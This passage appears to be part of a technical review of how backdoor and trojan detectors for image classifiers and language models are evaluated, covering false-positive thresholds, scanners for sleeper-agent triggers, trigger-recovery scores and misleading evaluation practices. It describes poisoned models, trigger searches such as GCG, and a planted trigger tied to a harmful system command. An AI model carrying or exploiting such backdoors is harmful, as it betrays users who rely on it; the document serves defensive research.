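Suppose the sizes for a ten-class model are 60, 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110. The median is 99 and the MAD is 6, so the class with size 60 has an index of 39 / 8.9, or 4.4. If that class's size were 80, its index would be 2.1, and Neural Cleanse would still flag the model.

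In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. The rule tests every class, so a clean model with more classes is more likely to be flagged. If the sizes were independent and the spread known exactly, the rule would flag 21% of clean models with ten classes and 63% of those with 43. Keeping the false positive rate at 5% would require a cutoff of about 2.6 standard deviations for ten classes and 3.0 for 43.

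In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on clean models from four datasets. They compared it with ABS, which stimulates individual neurons, with FeatuRE, which reconstructs triggers in a network's internal features, and with their own detector, MIST. The first column of results gives the rate that the bell-curve argument predicts for Neural Cleanse at a cutoff of 2. The other columns give the number of clean models flagged out of ten.

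| Dataset and number of classes | Predicted, Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse | ABS | FeatuRE | MIST, one update | MIST, two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 8 | 17% | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 21% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SVHN, 10 | 21% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GTSRB, 43 | 63% | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The results for Neural Cleanse are close to the prediction, but ten models per dataset are too few to confirm it, and traffic signs may differ from the other images in other ways that matter. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, Neural Cleanse flagged all ten models with a patch backdoor, seven of the ten clean models, and four of the ten with WaNet, the warping attack. It therefore flagged clean models more often than models with WaNet.

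MIST takes its threshold from a fitted distribution. It is meant for a company that has a trusted model and wants to check an update trained on data it cannot fully vet. The company first simulates harmless updates. It splits its trusted data in half, trains a model on one half, fine-tunes it on the other, and records for each class how much the distribution of values in the last convolutional layer changed. Pasini and colleagues repeated this 15 times to get a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. For the real update, with a vector of changes x, MIST computes

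D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

which measures how unusual the changes are, allowing for classes that tend to change together. If harmless changes follow a bell curve in every direction, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. The threshold is the 0.999 quantile of that distribution, about 29.6 for ten classes, so only one harmless update in 1,000 should exceed it.

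The measured false positive rate (FPR) depended on how far the model had moved from the reference. After one update, MIST flagged none of the 40 clean models, which is consistent with the intended FPR of 0.1% but also with 7%. The published results repeat these 40 models for each of eight attacks, so the 320 clean entries are not separate models. After one more harmless update, MIST flagged 6 of 40, or 15%, 150 times the intended rate. The simulated updates covered only one step of fine-tuning, and two steps changed the model more. Pasini and colleagues recommend refitting the distribution whenever new clean data becomes available.

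The TPR stayed around 90% in both tests, and average accuracy over equal numbers of clean and backdoored models fell only from 95% to 89%. The change for the user is much larger than that drop suggests. If one update in 100 is backdoored, an FPR of 15% means that only about 6% of flagged updates are backdoored.

A third way to set a threshold makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The user scores n models known to be clean and sets the threshold at the highest score. Another clean model of the same kind then has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring above it, which is 1% with 99 models. This figure is an average over possible sets of 99, and the threshold from any one set could have a higher true FPR. With one set of 99, the user can be 95% sure only that the FPR is below about 3%. To be 95% sure that it is below 1%, the user needs 299 clean models. These must be separate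 from the models used to report the detector's results.

The requirement that the models be "of the same kind" is the hard one to meet. A company that bought one sign classifier would have to train 299 more with similar data, architecture and settings, without knowing exactly what the seller did. MIST's second update shows that a small change can make clean models differ from those used to set the threshold.

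Some papers report only the anomaly index of their test models. Abad and colleagues list this index among the less common metrics that make defenses hard to compare. For example, indices of 3.5 for a backdoored model and 1.2 for a clean one show that those two models fall on the right sides of the cutoff, but they do not give a false positive rate.

### Scanners for language models

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT's decision rule. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, BAIT starts the answer to many ordinary prompts with that token and examines how the model continues. Most tokens lead to continuations that vary with the prompt. If a token begins the attacker's target, a backdoored model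 tends to complete the target whatever the prompt, and BAIT flags the model. A clean model may also have stock phrases, such as a standard disclaimer, so the FPR depends on how consistent a continuation must be for BAIT to flag the model.

According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 language models with six types of attack, against about 0.61 for the detectors it was compared with. An AUROC of 0.98 does not determine the TPR at a low FPR. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR would be 96% for a curve shaped like A's and 25% for one shaped like B's. The number of models also limits how precisely the FPR can be estimated. If half of the 153 were clean and BAIT had flagged none of them, its true FPR could still be almost 4%.

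Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. It relies on a finding in the accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts a model with the special markers of its chat format, which often makes the model repeat parts of those examples. The scanner then ranks recurring strings as possible triggers, using signs such as how strongly a string draws the model's attention and how much it narrows the range of likely outputs.

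Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) claims a low false-positive rate but gives no number. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* gives the number of backdoored models as 47. The additional six are probably models trained to write insecure code, a behavior with no fixed output. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them.

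Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner has a low FPR. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag none of 13 about half the time. If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, fewer than 2% of that scanner's flags would be correct. Microsoft's result is still encouraging, because its scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target, and Microsoft could test it on many more clean models without planting any backdoors. Microsoft recommends using it only as one of several defenses.

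Scanners that search for triggers can also find patterns that affect a model's output for ordinary reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of the word "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to classify a review as "positive". A search for words with that effect would find it even in a clean model, so the paper recommends excluding words with strong natural links to the suspected target. The problem is older in image classifiers, where *DISTIL* (2025) notes that trigger searches can confuse real triggers with adversarial perturbations, which are small, optimized changes that fool almost any network.

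### Clean models that many detectors flag

Some false alarms may point to real weaknesses. A model can acquire a trigger-like weakness, called a natural trojan, in ordinary training without an attacker. Researchers in the TrojAI program prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent. Their example is a classifier of aerial photographs that associates soccer fields with schools. It might label a military base as a school if the base has a soccer field, and an adversary could build a field there to cause that error.

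For each of the first 12 rounds, the researchers took every team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified at a threshold of 0.5. The lists contain 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share varied from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

These models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. In round 5, half of the 36 listed models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused the detectors no trouble. The researchers also tested each setting separately against a 95% threshold, which about one irrelevant setting in 20 would pass by chance. Adversarial training passed in both round 4 and round 5, so its result is less likely to be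 due to chance. But it remains unproven that the listed models had natural trojans, since the detectors may have done badly on an unfamiliar dataset.

Shared errors, whatever their cause, weaken the obvious remedy of requiring two detectors to agree when the base rate is low. Two detectors that each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would together have a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 0.25% if their errors were independent. With one backdoored model per 1,000, precision would rise from 1.8% to about 24%. If both detectors flag the same clean models, requiring agreement barely improves precision.

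### Searching clean models for triggers

The TrojAI researchers then tested for weaknesses directly, using the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. They optimized patches to make a model assign signs of one class to a single wrong class, and ran each attack five times on both clean and backdoored models. The patches came in three sizes and were placed either on the sign or in the background. Small patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of its area, had the same form as the round's polygon triggers.

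Large background patches had a high ASR on both clean and backdoored models, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign exceeded 80% ASR only on backdoored models, often because the search had rediscovered the planted backdoor. When the attacker had targeted the sign's class, 73% of these patches made the model predict the attacker's chosen label. After the researchers removed the rediscovered triggers, the ASRs on clean and backdoored models were similar.

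They concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, which almost always worked, and that these vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the program's metrics. Round 11 is a poor test of the second claim because only one of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half of the detectors, which left almost no shared false alarms to explain. The patch tests do not show what happened in round 5, which used text inputs and had 36 such models.

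A third analysis measured weaknesses in a classifier of satellite photographs. The researchers compared its error rates on images of the same class under different conditions, such as time of day or cloud cover, and scored each difference by

z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of n and n′ images, and p* is the error rate of both groups combined. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate on the rest with a z of −14.3, far beyond what chance would produce.

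z grows with the number of images as well as the difference in error rates, so a large z does not necessarily mean a serious weakness. If the error rates are 33% and 30%, z is 1.4 with 1,000 images in each group and 14 with 100,000. A difference in error rates between existing photographs also does not show that an attacker could cause that difference. Images from different hours may also come from different regions, and the same class had a z of −15.5 for one band of longitudes. The researchers proposed checking whether models with high scores cause more false alarms but left that for future work.

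TrojAI has even less evidence on natural trojans in language models. Its study of them describes how biased or misleading training data could produce one, but the experiments used only clean models and models with planted backdoors. In a test with five prompts per trigger, attention to a trigger word was higher in Gemma 2 models that had been poisoned with that word. This supports one of the signs that Microsoft's scanner uses, but the test did not measure how often a natural trojan would set off a scanner.

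### Whether such a flag is an error

Flagging a natural trojan is an error when the detector is meant to find tampering. A company that wrongly concludes its supplier planted a backdoor might reject every other model from that supplier. The same flag may be a useful warning when the goal is to decide whether the model is safe to use, since an attacker can exploit a weakness without having created it.

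If a detector flags a clean model because of a real weakness, an evaluator should still count the flag as a false positive when computing an FPR. Almost any image classifier will fail on a sufficiently large optimized patch, so counting every such weakness as a backdoor would leave hardly any clean models, and a detector that flagged everything would look nearly perfect. The evaluator can separately report how well the detector's pattern works on new images. A small patch deserves attention if its ASR on a clean model is 90%, but probably not if it is 15%.

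Intent can be just as hard to classify when someone planted the trigger deliberately. Some developers fingerprint a model by training it to give a secret response to a secret phrase, so they can later prove the model is theirs. Microsoft lists these fingerprints among the backdoors its scanner may miss, and under that classification a missed fingerprint is a false negative. A buyer who only wants to know about attackers would count a flag on the same model as a false positive.

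## Scoring recovered triggers and flagged inputs

Some detectors also identify the attacker's target class, reconstruct the trigger, or flag the inputs that contain it. An evaluator who planted the backdoor can check each of these results, but they need separate scores because a detector that gets one right often gets another wrong.

### The target class and the position of the patch

In one track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams received 1,000 backdoored image classifiers and named the target class of each. Their score was target-label accuracy, the share of target classes they named correctly. Mazeika and colleagues report 98.6% for the winning team, HRI, and 55.7% for Neural Cleanse, the best of three older methods. Random guessing would have scored about 6%, since the classifiers came in equal numbers from datasets with 10, 10, 43 and 100 classes. Every classifier had a backdoor,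 so the accuracy does not show whether a method would also name a target class for a clean one.

In another track, teams predicted which pixels of the image the trigger patch covered. The organizers scored each prediction by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both the predicted and the true patch) / (pixels in either)

Small errors lower IoU sharply. Suppose the true patch is 5 by 5 pixels. A predicted patch of the same size that is one pixel too low and one too far right shares 16 of the 34 pixels that either patch covers, for an IoU of 47%. If it is two pixels off in each direction, the IoU is 9/41, or 22%. A 10-by-10 square that contains the whole true patch has an IoU of 25%.

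HRI also won this track, with an average IoU of 28.4%, compared with 6.6% for Neural Cleanse. An average of 28% could come from many partial matches or from a few excellent predictions among complete failures. Mazeika and colleagues note that HRI's predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time, so partial matches were probably common.

They also caution that a perfect IoU may be too much to expect, because an attack can accidentally create additional triggers. To limit this, they had trained the classifiers to behave normally when the trigger was wrong. That training makes another weakness of IoU matter more, which is that it measures only the patch's position and shape. These patches were filled with randomly colored pixels, so a predicted patch with the right position and shape but the wrong colors would have an IoU of 100% and still might not activate the backdoor.

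### Recall and REASR

For the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers fine-tuned each language model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to 10 different triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." and the target is a harmful system command. Teams received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80, they submitted 20 guesses at the triggers.

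Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the definitions of the two scores. If Y is the set of true triggers for a target and X the set of guesses, then

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where the sum runs over the true triggers y, and the maximum is over the guesses x. Each true trigger is thus compared with the guess most like it. The overall recall is the average over all targets.

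BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. The guess "spending a chunk of my time on music" shares four of its eight words with the trigger above. The fractions for runs of two, three and four words are 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5, and the geometric mean of all four fractions is 0.35. BLEU then multiplies this mean by a penalty for guesses shorter than the trigger, here e^(1 − 10/8), or 0.78. The guess therefore scores 0.27, even though it has nothing to do with the trigger beyond one common phrase.

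The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures whether the guesses work. The evaluator gives each guess to the model, lets it write as many characters as the target has, and compares the output with the target:

REASR = (1/N) · Σ BLEU(output, target)

This REASR is an average similarity, not the share of successes its name suggests, so an output that nearly matches the target gets partial credit.

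The organizers ranked teams by the average of recall and REASR. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller of the two models, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

| Method | Recall | REASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.079 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.218 |
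| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.577 |

All six methods search for a string that makes the model produce the target. The winning team's version almost always found one, but its recall was no better than that of sentences picked at random from text resembling the known triggers. Maloyan and colleagues report a recall of 14% to 17% for such sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 14% as the baseline, which would put its figure for the best team's gain at 2.7 points.

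A recall of 0.167 therefore does not mean that the team recovered a sixth of the triggers. Straznickas and colleagues, whose team won the track for the smaller model, write that nobody identified the planted triggers. A method that recovered exactly one of the ten triggers for every target, with no partial matches to the others, would have a recall of 10%, lower than that of the random sentences. Counting exact matches separately would avoid this problem. The average of the two scores, 0.577, is also misleading because it looks like partial success at both tasks.

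### Why an unplanted string can work

The searches score a string by how likely it makes the target, so the string they find need not resemble the planted trigger. GCG, for example, starts with any string, uses the model's gradients to find word replacements that should make the target more likely, tests some of them, keeps the best one and repeats. A language model accepts so many possible strings that many of them can produce the target even though nobody trained the model on them.

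Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting the search at the planted triggers. If a planted trigger were the best string in its neighborhood, the search would stay there. The search stayed at about 33% of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, but at only 5.5% in an earlier version. For the rest, a small change produced a string that made the target even more likely. The organizers had trained the final model to resist such searches, which probably explains the improvement. Starting from a known trigger for an unrelated target also sped up the search, sometimes cutting it to between one and three steps, but the team could not explain why.

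*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also finds triggers that work without matching the planted ones. It searches for triggers that make a model answer harmful questions, and most of those it finds are unreadable strings unrelated to the planted triggers. On 712 harmful questions, their average ASR is less than 5% lower than that of the planted triggers, and on some models it is higher. The paper cites this as validation of its detector. But GCG can also make safety-trained models without backdoors answer harmful questions, so the ASR is evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that it exceeds what the same search achieves on a clean model. The 2023 challenge would have allowed that comparison, because the teams had the original model as well as the backdoored one.

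Some strings that activate a backdoor are close to the planted trigger but don't match it exactly. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans small add-ons for image generators, and found that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens the model represents similarly, also activate the backdoor. An evaluator must decide whether to accept these. The scoring in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* accepts a fragment but rejects near-synonyms, along with decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but that the model learned to treat as harmless. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into four tokens, the method succeeds if its top candidate out of 49,152 is any one of the four. A random candidate would succeed about once in 12,000 tries, so a hit is strong evidence, and an auditor could then try likely completions. BLEU would give the single word "ledger" a score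 close to zero.

Which score matters depends on the user's goal. A company that wants to know whether someone could exploit its model can learn that from any string that works. To search its logs for past attacks, it needs the planted trigger, and the strings from a method with a REASR of 100% might not match any of those attacks. A real defender also wouldn't have the list of targets that the challenge provided, and couldn't compute either score without it. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later competition on code-writing models that also provides the targets and uses recall and REASR.

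### Whether people can recognize the trigger

For images, an evaluator can also test whether a reconstruction helps a person identify the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) introduced this test with 12 backdoors, and a 2024 competition reused it. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, each entrant submitted ten images or captions per backdoor, and 100 people answered a multiple-choice question about each trigger. Each question had eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best method before the competition had reached 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, by Yun and others, beat that record.

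The results differ greatly between triggers, which the averages don't show. Reese and colleagues give the results for FEUD, an entry that searches for a trigger patch, uses one model to caption it, and uses another to redraw it so that it looks more natural. The triggers were patches, objects in the scene, or styles applied to the whole picture.

| Kind of trigger | People who recognized each trigger | Average | ASR of the planted triggers |
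|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% | 92% to 98% |
| Object | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% | 31% to 43% |
| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% | 82% to 100% |

FEUD averaged 45% over all 12 triggers, the second-best result in the competition but below the earlier record. It did no better than guessing on style triggers. Stronger backdoors were not easier to recognize. Only 5% of people recognized the elephant-skin trigger, which worked on every test image, while 85% recognized the fork trigger, which worked on 31%.

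People did worse than guessing on three triggers, so the images seem to have led them to a wrong option. The jaguar trigger suggests one way this can happen. Its target class was the vizsla, a dog breed, and FEUD's caption described a dog standing in grass. The search had apparently reconstructed the target class instead of the trigger, even though FEUD includes a penalty meant to prevent that.

Multiple choice makes the task easier than it would be for a real investigator, who has no list of options. The competition also had a harder test, where entrants had to name four secret triggers by any method. Two of the five entries named all four, and FEUD named three. All four triggers were objects, so the test did not measure whether entrants could name a style trigger. Neither test included classes without a backdoor, where a convincing picture of a trigger would be a false alarm.

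### Flagging inputs

For a detector that screens inputs, the TPR is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, and the FPR is the share of clean inputs that it flags. The evaluator has to decide how to count triggered inputs that fail to fool the model. If the ASR is 90%, a tenth of the triggered inputs fail, and a detector that doesn't flag them may lose up to 10 points of TPR without missing a successful attack.

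A user can set a threshold that limits the FPR without knowing anything about the trigger. In 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, proposed a rule that works with any detector whose score rises with suspicion. The user scores n clean inputs, chooses a maximum FPR α and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, and finds the threshold λ for which

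F(λ) = 1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where F(λ) is the share of the clean inputs that score at or below λ. The square root is a safety margin, because the highest scores in a sample may be lower than those in the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the FPR on future clean inputs is then at most α.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. For a maximum FPR of 5%, F(λ) must therefore be 99.3%, which leaves only 7 of the 1,000 clean inputs above the threshold. This rule is stricter than necessary. An exact binomial calculation gives the same guarantee with 38 inputs above the threshold, and the lower threshold would catch more triggered inputs.

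For a maximum FPR of 1%, the margin is larger than α, so the formula gives a share above 100%. Xian and colleagues then set the threshold at the highest clean score, but their guarantee no longer applies. Restoring it would take about 18,400 clean inputs. The exact calculation is again more favorable, since a threshold at the highest of 1,000 clean scores keeps the FPR below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

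The guarantee holds only if future clean inputs come from the same population as the sample. A company that sampled street signs in summer could see far more false alarms once the signs have snow on them. Xian and colleagues offer no similar guarantee for the TPR in practice, because the user does not know what triggered inputs look like. Their rule tests whether an input looks clean, so it can flag an unusual photograph and miss a trigger that barely changes the score. As with models, the share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate.

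One paper evaluates its own detector by AUROC on 14 attacks and claims an improvement of up to 300% over STRIP, an older method. STRIP blends each input with other images and flags it if the model's predictions hardly vary. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so STRIP's must have been 0.25 or less on the attack with the 300% improvement. Reversing STRIP's scores on that attack would have given an AUROC of at least 0.75, and comparing the new detector with that value is fairer than quoting the percentage.

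### Reading the backdoor from a model's activations

TrojAI's test teams also studied whether a language model's internal activations reveal that a prompt has set off its backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe tests on 40 models, some with several backdoors. For each backdoor, the researchers collected the activations at the last token of many prompts and labeled a prompt active if it contained the trigger and the target appeared within the next 50 tokens. In each layer, they subtracted the other prompts' average activation from the active prompts' average. A linear probe then scores a new prompt by how far its activation in that layer lies along the direction of this difference.

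The AUROC of the best layer for each backdoor averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. The average describes few of the backdoors well, because the results fall into two groups:

| Where the target appeared in the training examples | Mean AUROC of the best layer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

The gap likely exists because the triggered prompts ended right after the trigger. If the model has learned to write the target immediately, the activation at that point must contain the information needed to start it. If the target can come later, the activation may not contain that information yet.

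The choice of clean prompts changed what the probes measured in the earliest layers. When those prompts ended at a random word, a probe did well even before the first layer, probably because it detected the trigger's last word. When the researchers ended the clean prompts with that same word, the AUROC before the first layer fell to chance. The choice made little difference in the later layers, and for most backdoors the AUROC leveled off after about the fourth layer.

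Training a probe takes labeled examples of prompts that set off the backdoor, so a defender who does not know the trigger could not build one this way. The averages are also somewhat optimistic about how well a working detector would perform, because the researchers picked the layer with the best AUROC on the test prompts for each backdoor. Picking it using the validation prompts they had set aside would have removed this advantage.

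## How evaluation choices make weak defenses look strong

Using the test prompts to pick each probe's best layer raised the reported AUROC without improving the probes. Evaluators make similar choices when they set a pass mark, combine results from several attacks, tune a defense or pick the backdoors to test it on. Any of these choices can make a weak defense look strong, even if the evaluator calculates every metric correctly.

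### Where to put the pass mark

Many papers call a defense successful if the ASR after repair is low enough, but the limit varies. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, require an ASR below 20%, as some earlier papers did. Song and colleagues require 10% or less, and Guo and colleagues expect roughly zero. The table applies these limits to one set of results from Pu and colleagues, taking "roughly zero" to mean below 1%. The results are for SCAnFT, a defense that looks for poisoned training images and makes the model unlearn them, on the Imagenette dataset. PhysicalBA is an attack that uses a logo as its trigger.

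| Attack | ASR after SCAnFT | Limit of 20% | Limit of 10% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 16.3% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Blended | 17.2% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SIG | 0.3% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| WaNet | 12.5% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| PhysicalBA | 10.8% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Pu and colleagues tested SCAnFT and six other older defenses against five attacks on each of four datasets. Of the 140 results, 50 are below 20%, 41 are below 10% and 24 are below 1%. Their own method, MeCa, was below 10% in all 20 of its tests and below 1% in 18, so the lenient limit helped the older defenses more than it helped MeCa.

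A defense that leaves the ASR just under 20% gives little protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. With ten independent tries, an attack with an ASR of 19% succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or 88%. The probability is 61% for an ASR of 9% and about 10% for 1%.

The 20% limit also does not account for accuracy. SCAnFT passed on all five Imagenette attacks but lowered average accuracy from 94% to 55%. On Tiny ImageNet, the DBR defense cut the patch attack's ASR to zero but left accuracy at 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing among the 200 classes.

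The limit on ASR can also affect which repaired model the evaluator reports. Song and colleagues reported the most accurate candidate with an ASR of at most 10%, and only 16 of their 48 results are below 1%. A 1% limit might have led them to choose different candidates in the other 32 cases, probably with lower accuracy, so those results are not necessarily failures by the stricter standard.

Evaluators can keep a conveniently chosen limit from making a defense look strong by stating any limit before they run the experiments and reporting every attack success rate next to the clean model's. The comparison requires training a clean model for each dataset and network, and readers no longer get a simple verdict.

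### One number for several attacks

Suppose a repair leaves ASRs of 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 54% against five attacks. The mean is 12% and the median is 2%, but an attacker who knows about the repair will use the fifth attack. The second row below shows a nearly identical case from Pu and colleagues' results.

| Defense and dataset | Mean ASR | Median ASR | Worst ASR | Attacks below 20% | Attacks below 10% |
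|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAnFT, Imagenette | 11.4% | 12.5% | 17.2% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SCAnFT, CIFAR-10 | 13.7% | 2.1% | 60.8% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| ABL, CIFAR-100 | 19.2% | 1.2% | 90.6% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

ABL on CIFAR-100 ranks first of the three by median but last by worst case. SCAnFT's worst attack on CIFAR-10 was WaNet, which had an ASR of 51.3% with no defense, so the defense seems to have made the attack stronger. ABL would pass the 20% limit on CIFAR-100 if the limit applied to the mean, even though SIG still worked on nine images in ten. Without SIG, a clean-label attack, ABL's mean would be 1.3%. Abad and colleagues say researchers largely overlook clean-label attacks, so many published averages may look better because they leave these attacks out.

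The mean is the expected ASR if the attacker picks one of the tested attacks at random. The worst case is the appropriate measure when the attacker knows the defense and can choose the attack. The share of attacks stopped falls between these two, but it depends on the threshold for counting an attack as stopped, as the first row shows.

Adding attacks to an evaluation can raise the worst-case figure but never lower it. A paper that tests fifteen attacks will therefore tend to report a worse figure than one that tests three, and the comparison is fair only over the same attacks. The figure also falls short of a real worst case unless the evaluator includes an attacker who designs the attack around the defense. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defenses they surveyed consider such an attacker. An evaluator also can't test only difficult attacks and assume that the defense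 stops easy ones. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, still had an ASR of 93.8% after the compatibility clustering defense was applied.

Reporting each attack in its own row, with the worst case marked, prevents a good average from hiding a defense's worst result. The same applies to averages of the DER over attacks and of accuracy over classes. The main extra work is training enough backdoored models, since most papers in the survey test only one to five attacks.

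### Runs that drop out of the average

Some averages include only the runs in which the defense worked. Song and colleagues report an ASR of 1.0% for NAD against WaNet on GTSRB. They repaired that model three times, but the average excludes two of the repetitions because no candidate reached an ASR of 10% or less. Including them would have raised the average above 7%. Across all the attacks and repairs in their main experiment, 28 of 162 repetitions had no qualifying candidate. Excluding these repetitions suits their study of what happens to individual classes when a repair passes the usual checks, but it would hide failures in a comparison of repairs.

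Missing runs also affect a score that Abad and colleagues propose for how consistently a defense works across datasets. The score is the average distance between the ASR on each dataset and the mean ASR over all datasets. A lower score means more consistency, so a useless defense that leaves an ASR of 95% on every dataset would get a perfect score of zero. The three defenses with scores closest to zero were I-BAU, Trap and Replace, and PDB. The first two left almost no accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB failed there completely, as Abad and colleagues point out.

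An evaluator can score each failed run with the ASR and accuracy the model had before the defense. This is a harsh penalty for a defense that only ran out of time or memory, so the evaluator should report the number and cause of failed runs alongside the average.

### Settings chosen with the trigger in hand

An evaluator who has the trigger can try a repair at several settings and keep the one with the lowest ASR. Suppose gentle pruning stops one attack and lowers accuracy by 1 point, while a second attack requires aggressive pruning that lowers it by 8 points. An evaluator who picks the setting separately for each attack reports that the repair stops both, with an average accuracy loss of 4.5 points. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used must either lose 8 points every time or leave the second attack working.

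BackdoorBench, a standard software package, can set ANP's pruning threshold by searching over values on the test data, according to Wei and colleagues. For a fairer comparison, they fixed the threshold at 0.4 for every attack. On GTSRB, ANP then left ASRs of 0.1% or less against three attacks and 81%, 99% and 100% against three others. Searching separately for each attack might have found thresholds that stopped some of the last three. Even the fixed value depended partly on test results, since Wei and colleagues chose it over the originally suggested 0.2 because it worked better.

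Unequal tuning has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues ran the rival repair methods mostly at BackdoorBench's default settings but adjusted their own method, D3, for harder tasks such as Tiny ImageNet. Some adjustment is reasonable, and they recommend ranges for the settings based on task difficulty, which a defender can judge without knowing the trigger. But readers cannot tell how much the same tuning would have improved the rival methods. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every method or tuning them all with equal effort.

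I-BAU lost much less accuracy on CIFAR-100 after tuning, which suggests that default settings can make a defense look much worse than it is. Abad and colleagues found that most of the defenses they reviewed had settings found by experiment, with no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation. If only the evaluator can find good settings for a defense, the defense is less useful than its best result suggests.

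A practical compromise is to tune on one attack and test on others. Guo and colleagues chose their method's settings using a patch attack on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then kept them for their other experiments. With this approach, results on the tuning attack are no longer independent evidence, and the settings may be poor for the other attacks. Here the tuning probably gave little unfair advantage, because the number of trusted images affected accuracy, which a defender can measure, but not the attack success rate.

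Even without tuning, an evaluator can make a weak defense look strong by repeating an experiment and keeping the best run. Suppose a repair leaves an ASR of 5% in half of its runs and 95% in the other half. The best of three runs has an 87.5% chance of showing 5%. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defense, and the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses, while accuracy mostly stayed stable. They recommend reporting the average and spread over several runs, but this takes more computing time. Their 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days, so running each ten times would have taken more than four and a half years on the same hardware.

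### Fitting a threshold to random scores

Choosing a detector's threshold on the same models used to test it can inflate its reported accuracy. Suppose a detector gives random scores to 10 backdoored and 10 clean models, and the evaluator picks the threshold that classifies the most of those 20 models correctly. The detector's reported accuracy will average 61.7%, although it would be right only half the time on new models.

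To calculate this, list the models from the highest score to the lowest and move the threshold down the list. Let S start at 0, rise by 1 at each backdoored model and fall by 1 at each clean one. At any point, S is the number of backdoored models flagged minus the number of clean models flagged. The number of correct verdicts is then 10 + S, because the detector starts with 10 correct verdicts on the clean models, gains one with each backdoored model it flags and loses one with each clean model. If M is the highest value that S reaches, the best threshold gives

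accuracy = (10 + M) / 20

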